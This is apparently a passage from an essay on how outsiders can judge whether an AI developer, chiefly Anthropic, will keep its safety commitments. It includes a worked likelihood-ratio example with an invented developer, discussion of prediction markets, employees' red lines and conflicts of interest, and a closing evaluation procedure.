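A single grade is easy to remember and lets people compare companies they will never study in detail. It also stops a company from answering every criticism by pointing to whatever it does best. Another reason to reach an overall verdict, according to Samin, is that people at Anthropic may have a detailed innocent explanation for each troubling fact but never look at all the facts together and ask what kind of company would be likely to produce them.

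However, an average can hide the weakness that matters most. Suppose one developer gets an A for testing its models and an F for protecting them from thieves, while another gets a C for both. They have the same average, but a regulator worried about theft should treat them differently. Ngo compared calling an organisation untrustworthy to calling a person unreliable. The description may be true, but it doesn't help predict what the person will do next.

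An overall grade is also probably not the only thing that puts pressure on companies. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Competitors know what to copy when a practice is named, but they can't learn that from an overall grade such as a C+.

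A grade is a reasonable summary for people who won't read further. But someone making a decision needs an estimate of how likely the developer is to do the particular thing she is relying on.

### A worked example

Alder is an invented developer. The applicant wants to know whether it would stick to a published safety rule even if this lost it a lot of money or let a competitor get ahead. She starts at even odds, or one to one. For each piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is above one if the evidence counts in Alder's favour. To turn the odds into a probability, she divides the odds by one plus the odds.

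| Evidence about Alder | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far | Final result without this item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It kept a cheap promise to publish system cards | 1.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 66% |
| It published good safety research | 1.3 | 1.43 to 1 | 59% | 62% |
| It dropped its pause commitment | 0.5 | 0.715 to 1 | 42% | 81% |
| It refused a lucrative contract on safety grounds | 3 | 2.145 to 1 | 68% | 42% |

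All four ratios are invented. For example, they reflect guesses that almost any developer would keep the promise that was easy to keep, and that a developer that would keep its commitments under pressure is three times as likely to refuse the contract as one that wouldn't.

Suppose the applicant learns that Alder publishes its system cards and papers as part of a campaign to recruit researchers who care about safety. She has already counted the system cards, and knowing about the campaign, she would expect the papers whether or not Alder would hold the line. She should therefore lower the papers' ratio from 1.3 to 1.0, which reduces the odds to 1.65 to 1, or about 62%.

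Leaving the refused contract out of the original calculation lowers the answer from 68% to 42%, a bigger change than leaving out any other item. The applicant should therefore spend her remaining time finding out how much Alder gave up by refusing it. If Alder had another buyer waiting, the ratio might be only 1.5, and the 62% would become 45%. Her starting point also matters, since a sceptic who began at 20% and accepted the same evidence would finish at 29%.

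The ratios also change with the question. Refusing a customer is weaker evidence about whether Alder would delay its strongest model, so the applicant might use 1.5 for the refusal and 0.3 for the dropped pause commitment, and get 33%. If she wanted to know whether Alder would enforce its limits on how customers use its models, she might use 6 and 0.9, and get 86%. An overall grade between the two would mislead her on both questions.

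The probability she needs before accepting depends on what she stands to gain or lose. If joining a company that gives way would harm her three times as much as joining one that holds firm would benefit her, she should accept only if the chance of it holding firm is above 75%. If the harm and benefit would be equal, the chance only has to be above 50%. Two applicants who both estimate 62% could therefore reasonably make different choices.

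### Where the estimate can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count one fact several times. If the applicant read three newspaper reports of Alder's refusal and treated each as new evidence with a ratio of 3, her 62% would rise to 94%, although Alder had refused only once. Bad news can be overcounted in the same way. An old pause commitment, its absence from the new policy and a critic's essay about the change are all evidence of a single decision.

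Missing information also needs a likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer promised computing power to a safety team and has never published the figures. If 60% of developers that delivered the computing power would publish them, and only 10% of those that didn't, then 40% of the first group and 90% of the second would stay silent. The ratio for silence is 40% divided by 90%, or about 0.44, which counts moderately against the developer. The British government's refusal to say which models it can test has a ratio close to 1, because the government would refuse whether or not the companies were cooperating.

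People often skip this step and treat a gap as suspicious or harmless according to what they already think. In an exchange with Hatfield-Dodds, one critic worried that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had taken so long to appoint directors. A former management consultant replied that a board may leave a seat empty for good reasons, such as waiting for a candidate to sell shares in a competitor. Both explanations are possible, so the delay alone is weak evidence.

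Comparing a developer only with worse rivals is another mistake. The same critic considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI, but added that this was not "a very high bar". In discussing Anthropic's promise to do at least as well as its competitors, Mowshowitz wrote that "reality does not grade on a curve". An applicant choosing between two offers needs to know which company is better, but a regulator doesn't need that comparison to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

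Comparisons can also be unfair in the other direction. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for what the reader saw as not taking safety seriously at all. If observers penalise only broken promises, developers can avoid penalties by making no promises.

Evidence also loses value as companies learn what outsiders reward. Amodei's story about recruits shows how quickly this can happen. The first company to adopt a practice may believe in it, but its competitors may copy it only because it attracts staff. The public can still benefit from the practice, but outsiders can no longer use it to tell the companies' motives apart.

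Mowshowitz expects this with risk reports, and doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and he takes this as a sign that it will produce one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic says it separated the two to keep the RSP focused on the most catastrophic risks. Even so, a regulator who received only the legal document would learn less about how the company makes decisions.

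### Fixing tests in advance

After an event, people can usually fit it to what they already believed. They have less room to do this if they wrote down beforehand what would change their minds.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up part of the lost time.

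People had already written down several tests that might apply. Mowshowitz's test was an extended and costly pause, but he didn't say how long or how costly, so people can disagree about whether six weeks is enough. The forecasting site Metaculus had a more precise question, copied in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training*, about whether any of the three companies would announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. A pause of any length would count, but the deadline was the end of 2025, so Anthropic's delay came 11 months too late.

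The delay is good evidence, previously missing from the record, that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without an accident forcing it to. It is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its promises, because Amodei presented the delay as a choice. He also announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, in an essay calling for new laws, so the company may have wanted the publicity as well as the time.

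The most instructive test is the prediction market that Habryka created in 2023 after his argument with Hubinger. In *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them*, users of the website Manifold bet play money on whether those commitments would delay Anthropic's work on more powerful models by a month or more. Habryka and Hubinger had to agree on the answer, and if they couldn't, Habryka would ask five named people in turn to decide. If Anthropic changed its commitments, a pause under stronger ones could still count, but if the new ones weren't clearly stronger, Habryka would settle the market as "no", reasoning that the originals had not really mattered.

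Traders in the market put the chance of a pause at 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. By April 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its 2023 security commitments, they put it at about zero. Anthropic's recent delay is longer than a month, but it doesn't help the "yes" side because the dropped commitments cannot have caused it.

The low price supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because only 29 people had traded by October 2025 and, more importantly, the answer would also be "no" if Anthropic had met every security requirement on time and never needed to pause. Habryka himself had argued in 2023 that the requirements were a checklist Anthropic could simply complete. One trader worried instead that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token improvement and carry on, which would count as a "yes". A better question would have been whether Anthropic would go ahead with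 a model after missing its own security standard.

Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* included a more useful test, which was whether, by July 2026, Anthropic would agree to "all lawful use" of its models or otherwise make clear that no restrictions applied. Agreeing would have been hard to explain as anything but giving in. The market was open by 23 February, three days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms.

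### Hatfield-Dodds's red lines

Employees can set tests for their own company in advance. Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote down conditions for leaving Anthropic before he joined, and added others as new topics came up. He has published only a sample of these conditions. He would leave if he thought Anthropic was bad for the world on balance, if it abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, or if he lost trust in the integrity of its leaders. He would also leave if Anthropic severely or wilfully violated the RSP, or misled the public about it.

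A critic guessed that Hatfield-Dodds did not consider the February 2026 rewrite of the RSP a violation, and asked what would count as one. Hatfield-Dodds confirmed the guess and gave five examples. The table lists each example with the ways an outsider might find out about it, based on the current policy.

| Violation | How an outsider might find out |
|---|---|
| Justifying a risk by pointing to competitors' models without approval from the board and the Trust | A director or trustee could object publicly, or an outside review of procedures, due about once a year, could find it |
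| Breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is clearly in the lead | This would be difficult, because Anthropic expects that it often won't know whether it is in that position |
| Knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report | A reviewer who has also read the private version could compare the two |
| Removing too much from the version that outside reviewers read | The reviewers could complain, since the policy lets them publish concerns about how Anthropic treated them |
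| Retaliating against someone who reports a violation | The employee could speak out, because Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns |

The examples are much more specific than a general promise to leave if things go badly. But Anthropic may never trigger them, because it can rewrite the policy before it breaks a rule. Mowshowitz says that when a document can change at any time, "the central principle is trust". Hatfield-Dodds answers that a sufficiently bad rewrite might cross one of his other lines, but those depend on his own judgement, so nobody else can say in advance when he would have to leave.

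The line about the Trust has a similar gap. The critic who worried about slow appointments thought the Trust might keep all its legal powers and still defer to Anthropic's managers in practice, in which case nobody would need to abolish it. Hatfield-Dodds replied that the trustees' formal control is different from the managers' influence, and that the Trust is a backstop. An outsider could check for two of the signs of independence the critic suggested: trustees who work full time, and a safety researcher whom the Trust employs and Anthropic can't dismiss.

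Some of the lines may be tested soon. METR found that the August risk report understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. This comes close to the third example, though people could disagree about whether the report was misleading and whether anyone knew that it was. Anthropic has since said that it has met its threshold for automated AI research, so its policy requires an outside review if it heavily redacts the next report, which is due by February 2027.

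Making such lists public might not help much. In *when would you leave anthropic notes*, lovkush describes suggesting that researchers at AI companies publish their red lines, and being told that people would copy and paste a standard statement with no consequences. lovkush then proposed that they state every six months that they have weighed the risks and benefits and decided to stay or leave. That would force them to reconsider regularly, but outsiders would have nothing to check. A dated list of specific events is more useful, even if its author shows it only to one trusted person outside the company.

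### Who is judging

Nearly everyone who knows enough to judge an AI developer has some connection to one. Hubinger, who must help settle the prediction market, works at Anthropic, and Karnofsky, one of the five people who might have to break a tie, later joined the company. Requiring Hubinger to agree with a critic such as Habryka is a sensible safeguard, because the two have opposing loyalties.

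Equity is the clearest conflict of interest. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader argued that people who influence risk assessments at AI companies should ideally sell their shares in those companies. An Anthropic employee with equity replied that "this doesn't affect my decisionmaking that much", and that the good the money could do was worth it. The employee had considered irrevocably pledging all of the equity to charity, but mainly as a signal to others. The reply may be accurate, but it is weak evidence, because someone whose judgement the shares had distorted would probably say the same thing.

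Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its risk reports, and their managers, from having a financial interest in the company or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. No such rule covers the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally approve the reports.

Disclosure helps readers decide how much to discount an opinion. Karnofsky began *We're Not Ready*, his 2023 essay on pausing and scaling policies, by saying he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Hatfield-Dodds went further and resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Nobody can verify that he will follow this rule, but he at least made it before he needed it.

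Funding and access have subtler effects. A researcher may depend on a donor who holds shares in an AI company, and an evaluator may need the company's permission to continue its work. People with access also learn things they can't share. The critic who considered Anthropic the best governed company based this partly on "connections and private knowledge", which others can't weigh.

A person's earlier public statements can also distort their judgement. Someone who has predicted for years that a company will break its word has a reputation to protect, as does someone who recommended working there. Disappointment can have a similar effect. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, one reader of Mowshowitz's blog resolved to assume that the company would give in to the Pentagon and be "pleasantly surprised" if it didn't. This protects the reader from another disappointment, but it is a poor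 way to predict what the company will do.

A conflict of interest affects how likely someone is to make a claim whether or not it is true, but it doesn't make the claim false. Praise from a shareholder is therefore weak evidence, while an admission that hurts the speaker's own side is stronger. Thomas made such an admission when he said that he and other Anthropic employees had presented the early commitments as too ironclad.

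### A procedure for any developer

1. Write down the decision you have to make and the specific thing you need the developer to do. "Keep the safety team's computing power at its current level until 2028" is better than "care about safety".
2. Choose a starting probability from how comparable companies have behaved in similar situations. Then decide how high the probability would have to be for you to go ahead.
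3. List two or three future events that would change your mind in either direction, with dates and the names of people who could confirm them. Check that a trustworthy developer and an untrustworthy one would probably produce different results.
4. Collect the evidence and group together anything that comes from the same event, source or motive. Give each group one likelihood ratio, and do the same for information you expected to find but didn't.
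5. Beside each source, note any shares, job, funding, access or public position that could affect what it says. Do the same for yourself.
6. Multiply the ratios. Then replace the most influential one with the figure a reasonable critic would choose. If that changes your decision, investigate that item further or find an option that depends less on the developer, such as a written contract or a shorter commitment.
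7. Repeat the exercise in six months, or sooner if the developer changes its policy, using the events you listed in step 3.
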